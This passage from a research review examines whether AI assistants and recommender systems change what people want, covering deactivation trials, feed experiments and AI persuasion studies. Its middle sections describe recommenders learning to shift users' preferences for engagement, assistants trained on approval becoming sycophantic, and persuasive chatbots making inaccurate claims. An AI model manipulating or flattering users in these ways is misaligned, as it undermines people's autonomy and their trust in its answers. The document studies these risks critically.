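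Following the same people over time helps, because each person can be compared with her earlier self. When Heckman studied married women's employment this way, he found that past work did affect later work for women past their childbearing years, but that poor controls for the differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect. Even this method may not be enough, because people can change for other reasons, just as the contents of another of his urns change over time for reasons unrelated to the draws. If Ana starts a demanding job, she may use her assistant more and write fewer letters of her own, and someone comparing her with her earlier self would wrongly blame the assistant.

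Finding true state dependence also wouldn't show whether Ana's preferences or her skills had changed. Heckman defines it as a change in preferences, prices or constraints, so both slower writing and a weaker wish to write would count.

### What different trials can show

The most direct experiment is to give an assistant to a random half of a group of people who don't have one. If the halves later choose differently when the options take equal effort, the assistant is probably responsible. But this only shows how an assistant affects new users, and people who have never used one are becoming rare and may be unusual.

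In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign existing users to give up a technology for a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services. The one-day break was partly meant to reduce demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act or answer accordingly. If everyone has to give up AI at some point, it's harder for participants to tell which group they are in. The one-day break was also meant to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the groups may have been less alike at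 the end than at the start.

The study included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably left out some of the people who depend on it most.

Deactivation trials can detect only effects that begin to wear off during the trial, which is a serious limitation for studying preferences. If two years of use had permanently weakened people's wish to write, the wish would be just as weak in those who gave up their assistants for two weeks as in those who kept them. The trial would show no difference, just as it would if assistants had never affected the wish. Giving assistants to new users can reveal a lasting change, so the two designs work best together.

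Researchers can also keep measuring behavior after an intervention ends. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) paid some of their roughly 2,000 participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The payments had ended, so they can't directly explain the remaining gap. Allcott and colleagues call this habit formation, meaning that use today increases demand tomorrow. That definition covers changes in skill or preference as well as everyday habit. The shrinking gap looks more like an old habit returning than a lasting change in what people wanted, but six weeks is too short to see where it would settle.

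Questionnaires can measure broader aims that a choice task can't. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory groups ten basic values into four larger dimensions, which are openness to change, conservation, self-transcendence (caring about others) and self-enhancement (success and power). *Measuring the four higher-order values in Schwartz's theory* examines a 17-question version that a large panel survey has used every year since 2013. The correlation between people's scores one year and the next was between 0.65 and 0.69, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. So quite a few people's scores change within a year even without an experiment, partly because questionnaires are imprecise. If a user's score for caring about others drops over a year of using an assistant, the drop is evidence of an effect only if the scores of similar people without an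 assistant drop less.

*The Structure of Value Change* reports four studies that followed people over time, in which compatible values tended to move together and conflicting ones in opposite directions. This helps check whether such a shift is real. If an assistant made people care more about success, they should usually come to care less about helping others, and random error wouldn't produce that pattern. Still, value questionnaires are poorly suited to Ana's case, because she could lose all interest in writing letters and care about her friends as much as before.

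### What would count against each claim

A claim that survives every possible result isn't worth testing. A failure to find an effect does count against a claim, provided the trial is large enough. For a simple comparison of two averages, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, and about four times as many for a *d* of 0.1. With trials of that size, these results would be bad news for the five claims:

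- The adaptation claim holds that people come to want what the tool readily supplies. Give one group an assistant for a year, then ask everyone to choose between a polished email and one in their own voice, with both taking the same effort. If the two groups choose alike, their wants haven't adapted.
- For the displacement claim, the researcher has to make sure that the friend gets a letter either way, so that the only reason left to write is the writing. If people whose assistants have written for them for years still spend a free afternoon on it as often as everyone else, they have given up the practice without losing the wish.
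- The narrowing claim would fail if people with assistants kept up the ends that assistants serve badly, such as sitting with a sick friend. It would fail more badly if they used the time they saved to take up new ones.
- To test the delegation claim, a researcher could ask people to decide between a job abroad and an ageing father, and randomly vary which side the assistant favours. If their decisions don't follow its advice, they haven't handed over the judgement. (If the decisions do follow it, people may still have weighed the advice and found it convincing, so that result alone wouldn't confirm the claim.)
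- Once researchers have found a change, the unnoticed-change claim would fail if the people who had changed could describe it or predict their own new choices. This is a realistic test, since participants in the trial by Allcott and colleagues predicted quite accurately how the payments would affect their later use.

The last three are harder to test than the first two, because there is no standard way to count a person's goals or to tell whether she weighed advice before following it.

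### Short trials and other people's assistants

Most trials are too short to make this distinction. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have mostly judged chatbots by single conversations, when some effects on users build up over months. In its example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation might be curious, but mentioning them once a week for ten weeks may be a sign of something more serious. The controlled studies it describes lasted between three and twelve weeks.

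In Ana's sum, suppose *w* for seven of her friends starts at 60 and falls by half a minute a week. With the assistant available, she writes to them herself until *w* reaches 35, which takes 50 weeks. A twelve-week trial that counted letters would find no change, although her preference had been changing since the first week. Varying the checking time wouldn't reveal the change either, because at a *w* of 60 she would write the letter herself even if a draft took no time to check. The researcher would have to pay her to accept a draft. With a five-minute check, the smallest payment she would accept falls over the twelve weeks from the value of 25 minutes of her time to the value of 19, so a trial that measured this payment could detect the change long before she wrote fewer letters.

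With a five-minute check, the smallest payment she would accept falls over the twelve weeks from 25 minutes' worth of her time to 19 minutes' worth. A trial that asked her for this figure could therefore detect the change long before any letters went missing.

Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out of longer trials, and that people who know a researcher is logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently. People's goals also change over months for ordinary reasons, such as aging or new circumstances, so a year-long trial needs a comparison group for the whole year. Few people would agree to go without an assistant for that long. It would be easier to give everyone an assistant and randomly vary what it does, so that it drafts letters for half of them and only comments on the letters the other half write. That would test the effect of handing over the writing, but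 not of having an assistant at all.

The alternatives to trials don't solve this problem. Field studies of real conversations can cover long periods, but they can't establish causes, and companies hold most of the data. Researchers can also have a language model play a user over many simulated months, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that these simulations drift into unrealistic behaviour and can't reveal a risk missing from the model's training data.

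Self-reports need checking against behavior. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Those records covered fewer people and only one assistant, so the reports may still have been right. Reports of what people want are harder to check than reports of use, because there are no records of what people want.

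Finally, a trial that compares individuals can miss effects that come from other people's assistants. If friends' AI drafts make writing less enjoyable, they do so both for people who give up their assistants and for people who keep them, so the difference between the two groups won't include that loss. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, which leaves out the influence of one person's social media use on another's.

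## Do recommender systems change what people like, or only what they see?

Recommender systems are good for testing the adaptation claim, that people come to want what a tool readily supplies, because the company that runs one controls the supply. It can, for example, show a million people more short videos and see what they click on afterwards. Researchers were running experiments on these systems long before ChatGPT came out, but most of the experiments measure ratings, opinions or minutes of use, none of which is quite a preference.

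### Why it could pay to change the user

A recommender usually shows a user something, records whether she clicked, and adjusts to get more clicks. It can get them either by finding things she already likes or by showing her things that make her easier to please later.

Suppose a news app can show a user either an article or a short clip in each round. She clicks on an article with probability 0.60, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on the first clip with probability 0.50, and each clip the app shows her raises that by 0.02, up to a limit of 0.90. Over 100 rounds, showing only articles produces 60 clicks on average. Showing only clips produces an average of 13.8 clicks in the first 20 rounds, while her interest is rising, and 72 in the remaining 80, for a total of 85.8.

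Over the first five rounds, showing clips gets the app 0.3 fewer clicks in total than showing articles. The two policies get the same number in the sixth round, and clips get 0.3 more over the seventh to eleventh rounds, so the policies tie at 11 rounds with 6.6 clicks each. A system that plans ten rounds ahead will therefore show articles, and one that plans twelve rounds ahead will show clips. Engineers call the number of rounds a system plans ahead its planning horizon.

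This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, as long as the system's data shows that people who have seen many clips click on more of them. The clicks also don't show what has changed in the user, because any of three changes would produce the same 85.8 clicks. She may like clips more than she did. She may, as Stigler and Becker would suggest, have become better at enjoying them because she now gets the running jokes. Or she may open them without thinking.

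### Penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way companies could try to predict such shifts before they release a recommender. The method trains a model on past records of what a system showed people and what they chose. The model infers each user's preferences from their choices and learns how those preferences tend to change. It can then simulate how they would change under a new recommender. The inference depends on the assumption that, roughly, people usually pick what they would value most but sometimes pick something else.

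Carroll and colleagues list a few preference shifts that they consider fairly safe and penalise the recommender for straying from them, rather than trying to say which shifts are good. One is no shift at all, where the user keeps her initial preferences. Another is the way her preferences would have moved if a recommender had picked items at random, which they call the natural shift. The system's score is the sum of how much the user values its choices now and how much she would have valued them at the start and after a natural shift.

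They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check an inferred preference against a real person's true one. In the simulation, certain tastes made users more predictable and so easier to keep engaged. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users towards one of those tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement when judged by users' current preferences, but −0.08 by their initial ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 by current preferences and 6.21 by initial ones. A recommender that didn't plan ahead scored 5.71 and 1.99, so not planning ahead reduced the shift but didn't prevent it.

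The loss of engagement was 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company probably would not. It was only 14% when the recommender learned from the model's predictions of users instead of from the simulated users themselves. Carroll and colleagues also chose a set-up in which shifting people's preferences would increase engagement, so the result shows that the incentive can exist and that a penalty can counteract it, but not how often real recommenders act on the incentive.

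The penalty also has to be heavy enough. In the news app, if clicks and initial preferences count equally, articles score 60 + 60 = 120 and clips score 85.8 + 50 = 135.8, so the system still shows clips. It would return to articles only if initial preferences counted about 2.6 times as much as clicks. Adding the natural shift favors clips even more, because a random feed also changes what the user likes. It would show her a clip half the time, and after about 40 rounds that alone would bring her probability of clicking on one close to 0.90. Judged by those "natural" preferences, a feed of 100 clips is worth about 82 clicks.

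### Which version of the user should count?

The choice of baseline is part of a bigger problem, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with an example. For health reasons, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Months later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow, and even less clear if it spent those months easing her worries about her health because an unworried user is easier to satisfy.

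Standard methods for training AI systems represent what the user wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action, so they leave out the possibility that the system changes what she wants. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the user's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions change that state. The same action can then have one score before the user changes and another after, and somebody has to decide which to use.

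In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores this at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would score it at +100 every time. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, the system loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so its total is positive from the third step. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where the user has two possible states of mind and can't go back after switching. If the long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough planning horizon will always cause the switch. The clip example has the same structure, with 0.90 after the change and 0.60 without it.

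Shortening a recommender's planning horizon is only a partial remedy, because some kinds of influence increase engagement immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system optimized only for the next click will keep showing it, while one optimized over a longer period will stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count, and find a problem with each.

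| Whose judgement scores the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| The user at the end | It pays to win her over by then, by any means |
| The user at the start | The system holds her to old wishes she might have outgrown |
| The user as she would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping her do better than that, and may still influence her badly |
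| The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how she changes | There is often little the system can usefully do |
| The user now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version she could become, all of whom must be at least as happy with the system as without it | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

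Serving the user's initial wishes can change her too, though it may sound like the cautious choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would do this anyway and keep encouraging him indefinitely, however miserable he became.

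The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. If Bob's conspiracy videos were replaced with vegetables, which he hates now but would come to love, the numbers would stay the same, but most people would find the influence acceptable. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes count.

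### Training on approval

The same argument applies to AI assistants, which companies train partly on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an assistant's replies, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. People judge a reply after they have read it, so this resembles scoring by the user at the end. Sycophancy is roughly what one would expect from this training, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a reply can win approval by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

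Training on comparisons of single replies does not reward a system for spending three weeks making someone easier to please. Training an assistant on whether customers still subscribe a year later would use a much longer horizon. Suppose that each letter an assistant writes for Ana makes her slightly more likely to approve of the next one. An assistant trained on her approval over a whole year could then score higher by offering her finished letters from the start, even if she would have preferred help with writing her own. This can happen only if her own later reactions feed back into the training. If paid raters who have never met her do all the judging, changing Ana does not raise the assistant's score.

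A company might not notice from its approval ratings that something had gone wrong, because users tend to give high ratings to chats in which an assistant takes over their judgement, and they often prefer an assistant that flatters them.

### False stars

In the most direct experiments on whether recommenders change people, researchers mislead participants about their own taste. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review about a decade of this work in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. In a typical experiment, researchers secretly raise or lower the system's prediction of how many stars a participant will give a TV programme. The participant sees the altered prediction, watches the programme and then rates it. Each star added or removed moved participants' ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. Researchers found similar effects for films, songs and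 jokes.

The ratings also affected how much people would pay. In another set of experiments, participants could buy songs at a price they named, up to 99 cents. An extra star raised their offers by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. Carlson School's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) reports a smaller increase of 10 to 15%. The experiments were small, with 169 college students in total, according to the researchers' own account, reposted on a blog by Low (2018).

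Suppose a participant would have given a comedy three stars. The system predicts four, and she gives it 3.35. She may have enjoyed it more because she expected to laugh. She may have enjoyed it no more than she otherwise would have, but taken the prediction as evidence of what someone like her ought to think. Or simply having the number four in mind may have raised her answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring can't fully explain the effect, because according to *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), it depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, and it also appeared when the prediction was in stars and the answer in cents.

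One of the findings counts against a change in taste. When the researchers showed people a list of top recommendations without star ratings, it had no discernible effect on how they rated the items, whereas showing them a prediction of how much they would like an item led them to rate it higher. The simplest interpretation is that the predicted ratings changed what people believed about the programme or about themselves, and perhaps how they reported their opinion.

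The participants might have gone back to their own opinions the next morning. Adomavicius and colleagues write that there is little research on whether the effect lasts even a day. A better test of taste would be to offer participants two programmes a month later, without star ratings, and see whether those who had seen inflated predictions still chose differently from the others.

Even a brief effect could mislead the company, though. If a user's true rating is 3 and the system predicts 4, the prediction is off by one star. If the user then reports 3.35, the error looks like only 0.65, so the system seems more accurate than it is, and it uses the inflated rating to make its next prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven ways of displaying predictions and found that graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, but none removed the effect.

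### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the popular claim that YouTube makes people's opinions extreme by feeding them increasingly one-sided videos. They ran four studies with a total of 8,883 people on a website they had built to look like YouTube.

In the first three studies, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for one group, and two did for the other. Participants could skip the rest of any video after 30 seconds, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it.

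The recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals in the one-sided group chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than liberals in the balanced group did, and among conservatives the liberal share was 12 points lower. But if everyone had picked at random, the difference would also have been about 12 points, because the groups were offered different videos. There is no sign here that one-sided recommendations made people want one-sided videos more. People did have some preference for their own side to begin with, since liberals and conservatives in both groups picked it 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

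Attitudes barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects of the one-sided recommendations were too small to distinguish from zero. Both exceptions were in the third study, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth study, people couldn't choose their videos. Some were shown a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage, but this didn't shift attitudes substantially either.

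The measurements were sensitive enough to detect persuasion. Being assigned a liberal or a conservative opening video did affect moderates' attitudes, and some of these effects were two or three times the smallest effect of the recommendations that the studies could reliably detect. Slightly different recommendations mostly didn't change attitudes. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small number of susceptible people. Because the recommendations changed attitudes so little, the studies also can't show whether such changes fade.

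### Switching X's feed on and off

The best evidence about longer exposure on a real platform comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that added posts from other accounts and changed the order. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

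About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. For them, switching to the algorithmic feed moved political attitudes to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. This small shift would put about 55% of the switchers to the right of the average person who hadn't switched. The switchers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Their party loyalty didn't change, and neither did their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

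The other three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, and switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is that people who switch the algorithm off still follow accounts they found through it. The algorithm favoured posts by conservative activists, and newcomers began to follow some of them. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the newcomers followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. If the newcomers had gone back to the chronological feed, conservative accounts would have supplied 60% more of its posts than they did for people who had never left.

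The experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm changes people permanently, because it switched the algorithm on for one group and off for another, and never switched it off again for those whose opinions had moved. The two groups may also differ, since people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and someone who likes to control what she reads may react differently to losing that control. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality.

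Users' attitudes changed, but it isn't clear that their tastes did. A user who sees more posts about crime may come to believe that crime is more common, and so rank it higher as a problem, without caring any more about safety. If she follows a new account, she may have developed a new interest, or she may have found an account that suits an interest she already had.

In another experiment on X, from 2025, researchers used a browser extension to move posts up or down the feed if they expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected affective polarisation, which X's own algorithm had not changed. Reordering posts can therefore change how people feel about the other party when someone chooses the posts for that purpose.

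These results limit what we can conclude from earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation showed no detectable change. For a few years this was the best evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics. But the experiments only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either, even though switching it on did. Like deactivation experiments, they could detect only effects that wear off before the study ended, so they can't establish whether Meta's algorithms were harmless.

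### Time people would rather not spend

Changes in habit are easier to reverse than the X result might suggest. When Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment paying people to use social media less, most of the reduction disappeared within weeks of the last payment.

The same experiment, which ran in 2020, also let a random group of participants set daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and when the time ran out the phone blocked the app. Of the people who had this feature, 89% used it, though the researchers didn't pay them to. Their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

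Paying to have your phone block you makes sense only if you expect to be tempted to do something you don't want yourself to do. Economists call this a self-control problem, and it resembles Frankfurt's smoker who wishes she didn't want the cigarette. Using a model fitted to both parts of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

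The estimate predates the spread of short videos across every platform, and it comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study of their phone use. The researchers also helped participants set their limits step by step, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have less effect. When they reweighted the sample to resemble the US population, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose.

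None of this shows that social media changed anyone's taste. A person can enjoy a feed as much as she always did and still wish she spent less time on it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of the unwanted use at only $4.62 per person over three weeks, and note that people may overuse a product and still get a lot of value from it. But the finding matters for the incentive to change users, because nearly a third of the minutes a recommender is trained on come from behaviour that people would have prevented if they could have decided in advance. This is Alice's problem again, because what a person wants when she sets a limit in the morning conflicts with what she wants when she reaches it at night.

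### What carries over to assistants

An assistant that tells a reader "you'll love this novel" does much the same thing as a recommender that predicts four and a half stars. The false-star experiments suggest that her rating of the novel will drift towards the prediction, and it may drift further the more she trusts the assistant. Unlike a star rating, an assistant can also give reasons. These might strengthen the effect or help her notice that the prediction doesn't fit her, but the star experiments can't show which.

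Some of the lasting effect on X was in people's accounts, as a longer list of people to follow, and an assistant's stored notes could work the same way. If Ana's assistant recorded in March that she likes her letters short, it may still be drafting short ones in December, and an observer might conclude that her taste had changed. Researchers could check by erasing the stored notes for a random half of users like Ana. If those users soon went back to asking for long letters, the change had been in the account, but if they kept asking for short ones, their taste had more likely changed.

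The reassuring results from YouTube carry over less well to assistants. Participants had four videos to choose from and spent 23 minutes choosing, whereas an assistant often gives a single answer, and people may consult it every day for years. On the other hand, much of what a feed shows people is unrequested, while people usually go to an assistant because they want something. The size of the shift on X depended on what its algorithm promoted in the summer of 2023, so it can't be used to estimate the size of any effect an assistant might have.

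Companies' incentives also differ. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant mainly needs subscribers to renew, and it pays for the computing behind every reply, so it has less reason to want long conversations. But it does have a reason to want customers who would struggle without the product.

The largest gap is that the experiments cover only things people watch, read or listen to. They bear on whether people adapt to what is available, but not on what happens when an assistant does things in the user's place. Watching clips all evening leaves someone less time to write letters, whereas an assistant can write them for her.

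## Do conversations and co-writing with AI change values, or only opinions?

Most experiments on AI persuasion end by asking people how much they agree with a statement, such as "The death penalty should be legal." People can change their answer without changing their values.

Suppose Maya scores a planned bypass by giving it one point for each minute it would save commuters and taking off three for each hectare of woodland it would destroy. She expects it to save 10 minutes and destroy 4 hectares, so it scores 10 − 12 = −2 and she opposes it. Then she discusses it with an AI assistant. If she comes away believing that the bypass would save 15 minutes, it scores 15 − 12 = 3 and she supports it. Her attitude to the bypass has changed because a factual belief has changed, but she cares about woodland as much as before. If instead she still expects it to save 10 minutes but now takes off only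 two points per hectare, it scores 10 − 8 = 2, and she supports it because her value priorities have changed.

We can distinguish these cases by asking Maya about another scheme, but not by asking her about the bypass. A car park that saves 5 minutes and destroys 2 hectares scores −1 by her old weights and 1 by her new ones, so she will still oppose it if she has only revised her estimate for the bypass. Value priorities apply to many issues, so a change in them should also affect opinions on issues that never came up in the conversation.

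She might also talk about traffic for ten minutes and forget about the woods. The bypass then scores 10, until somebody mentions trees.

### Suggestions while writing

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

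Several of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, one group saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A second group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and a third had no help.

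On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so exposure to the arguments doesn't fully explain the shift.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. These people selected themselves, so their comparison with the unaided writers isn't properly randomised. But people who rejected every argument for testing were probably more sceptical about it to begin with, which would make the shift look smaller than it was. They may well have read the suggestions they rejected.

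In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who saw biased suggestions moved away from their earlier positions and towards the AI's, while the control group didn't move. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

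Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. People's opinions could have shifted without any change in their values. They may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it, or the AI's arguments may have been fresher in their minds.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) gives some support to the last explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas that an opinionated assistant had put in front of them. Maya could agree sincerely with every suggestion about traffic and still end up with an essay that leaves out the woods. (The findings are not strictly causal, as the paper acknowledges.)

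### Arguments about politics

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments in which AI systems openly tried to change people's minds. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's agreement with a policy statement by 9.4 points out of 100. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

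The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Using personal details about the listener added less than half a point.

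This suggests that many participants were like the version of Maya who learned that the bypass would save more time. Some of what they learned was wrong, since fact-checking rated 19% of the models' claims inaccurate, and about 30% in the most persuasive set-ups. But information can also draw someone's attention to a consideration they had neglected, so the result doesn't prove that only beliefs changed.

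In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that similar chats moved opponents of a candidate by roughly 10 points in Canada and Poland. But in the US, the chats seldom changed how people planned to vote.

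AI can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, which matters because effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always match. But someone who signs a petition because she learned something new about the issue hasn't changed her values either.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating values from facts in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate budget information, but one framed it neutrally, one appealed to values that favoured lower spending, and one appealed to values that favoured higher spending. Participants' preferences moved in the direction of the framing, but a third of conservatives resisted the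 chatbot that argued for cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases.

So an appeal to values can change an attitude while the facts stay the same. But this doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because the framing may have reminded people of something they already cared about. The experiment was also small and exploratory, and about a third of the 514 people recruited didn't finish or didn't meet its requirements.

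### Moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in the title of *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change their judgement of four of the acts. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

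When people had rated an act above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. When they had rated an act below 5, it argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. Only 26 of the 47 people who completed the follow-up contributed to the second result. Average ratings didn't change significantly after the neutral chats.

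One problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 on a whim will probably rate it lower next time, regardless of any conversation in between. The neutral chats followed both high and low ratings, so the downward and upward drifts would largely cancel out in their average. The drift could also grow over two weeks, as people forget their first answer. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have been a more convincing check.

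If the effect is real, it is still an effect on verdicts about particular acts. Another of the eight acts was a footballer passing only to his close friends. If talking about the manager had made people care less about favouritism in general, they should have become more lenient about the footballer too. Teng and colleagues compared ratings of discussed and undiscussed acts, but didn't report whether leniency spread between similar acts. Even the change in verdicts was fairly narrow, since the conversations had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved.

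### Three assistants that made no recommendation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured value priorities directly, using assistants that weren't trying to persuade anyone. They randomly divided 200 American adults into four groups of 50. Everyone read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice to the person facing each. In one, someone must choose between taking a better job in another city and staying in one that they and their partner like. In another, a young man who provides most of the care for a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away.

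After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a third of a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values. It describes people with various aims, and participants rated from 1 to 6 how similar each person was to them. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the average for conservation and self-transcendence ("social focus") from the average for openness to change and self-enhancement ("personal focus"). Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal items and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4, roughly where participants started.

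The groups differed only at the second dilemma. Three of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The assistant acted as a "thinking partner" and was instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The control group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma.

Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini. The standardised effects (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37) are between small and medium, about as large as those of exercises that psychologists have designed to change people's values. Most of the shift came from people rating self-enhancement (success and power) higher. They hardly rated caring for others any lower, so the shift doesn't fully show the trade-off that usually accompanies lasting changes in values.

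By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points among people who had talked to an assistant and rose by 0.11 in the control group. The control group's rise accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing, and may have happened because participants repeatedly read dilemmas and answered questions about values.

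One difference appeared at the third dilemma. People who had talked to an assistant had become more alike in how sharply they separated their most important aims from their least important ones, but not in which aims they put first. This result is hard to interpret.

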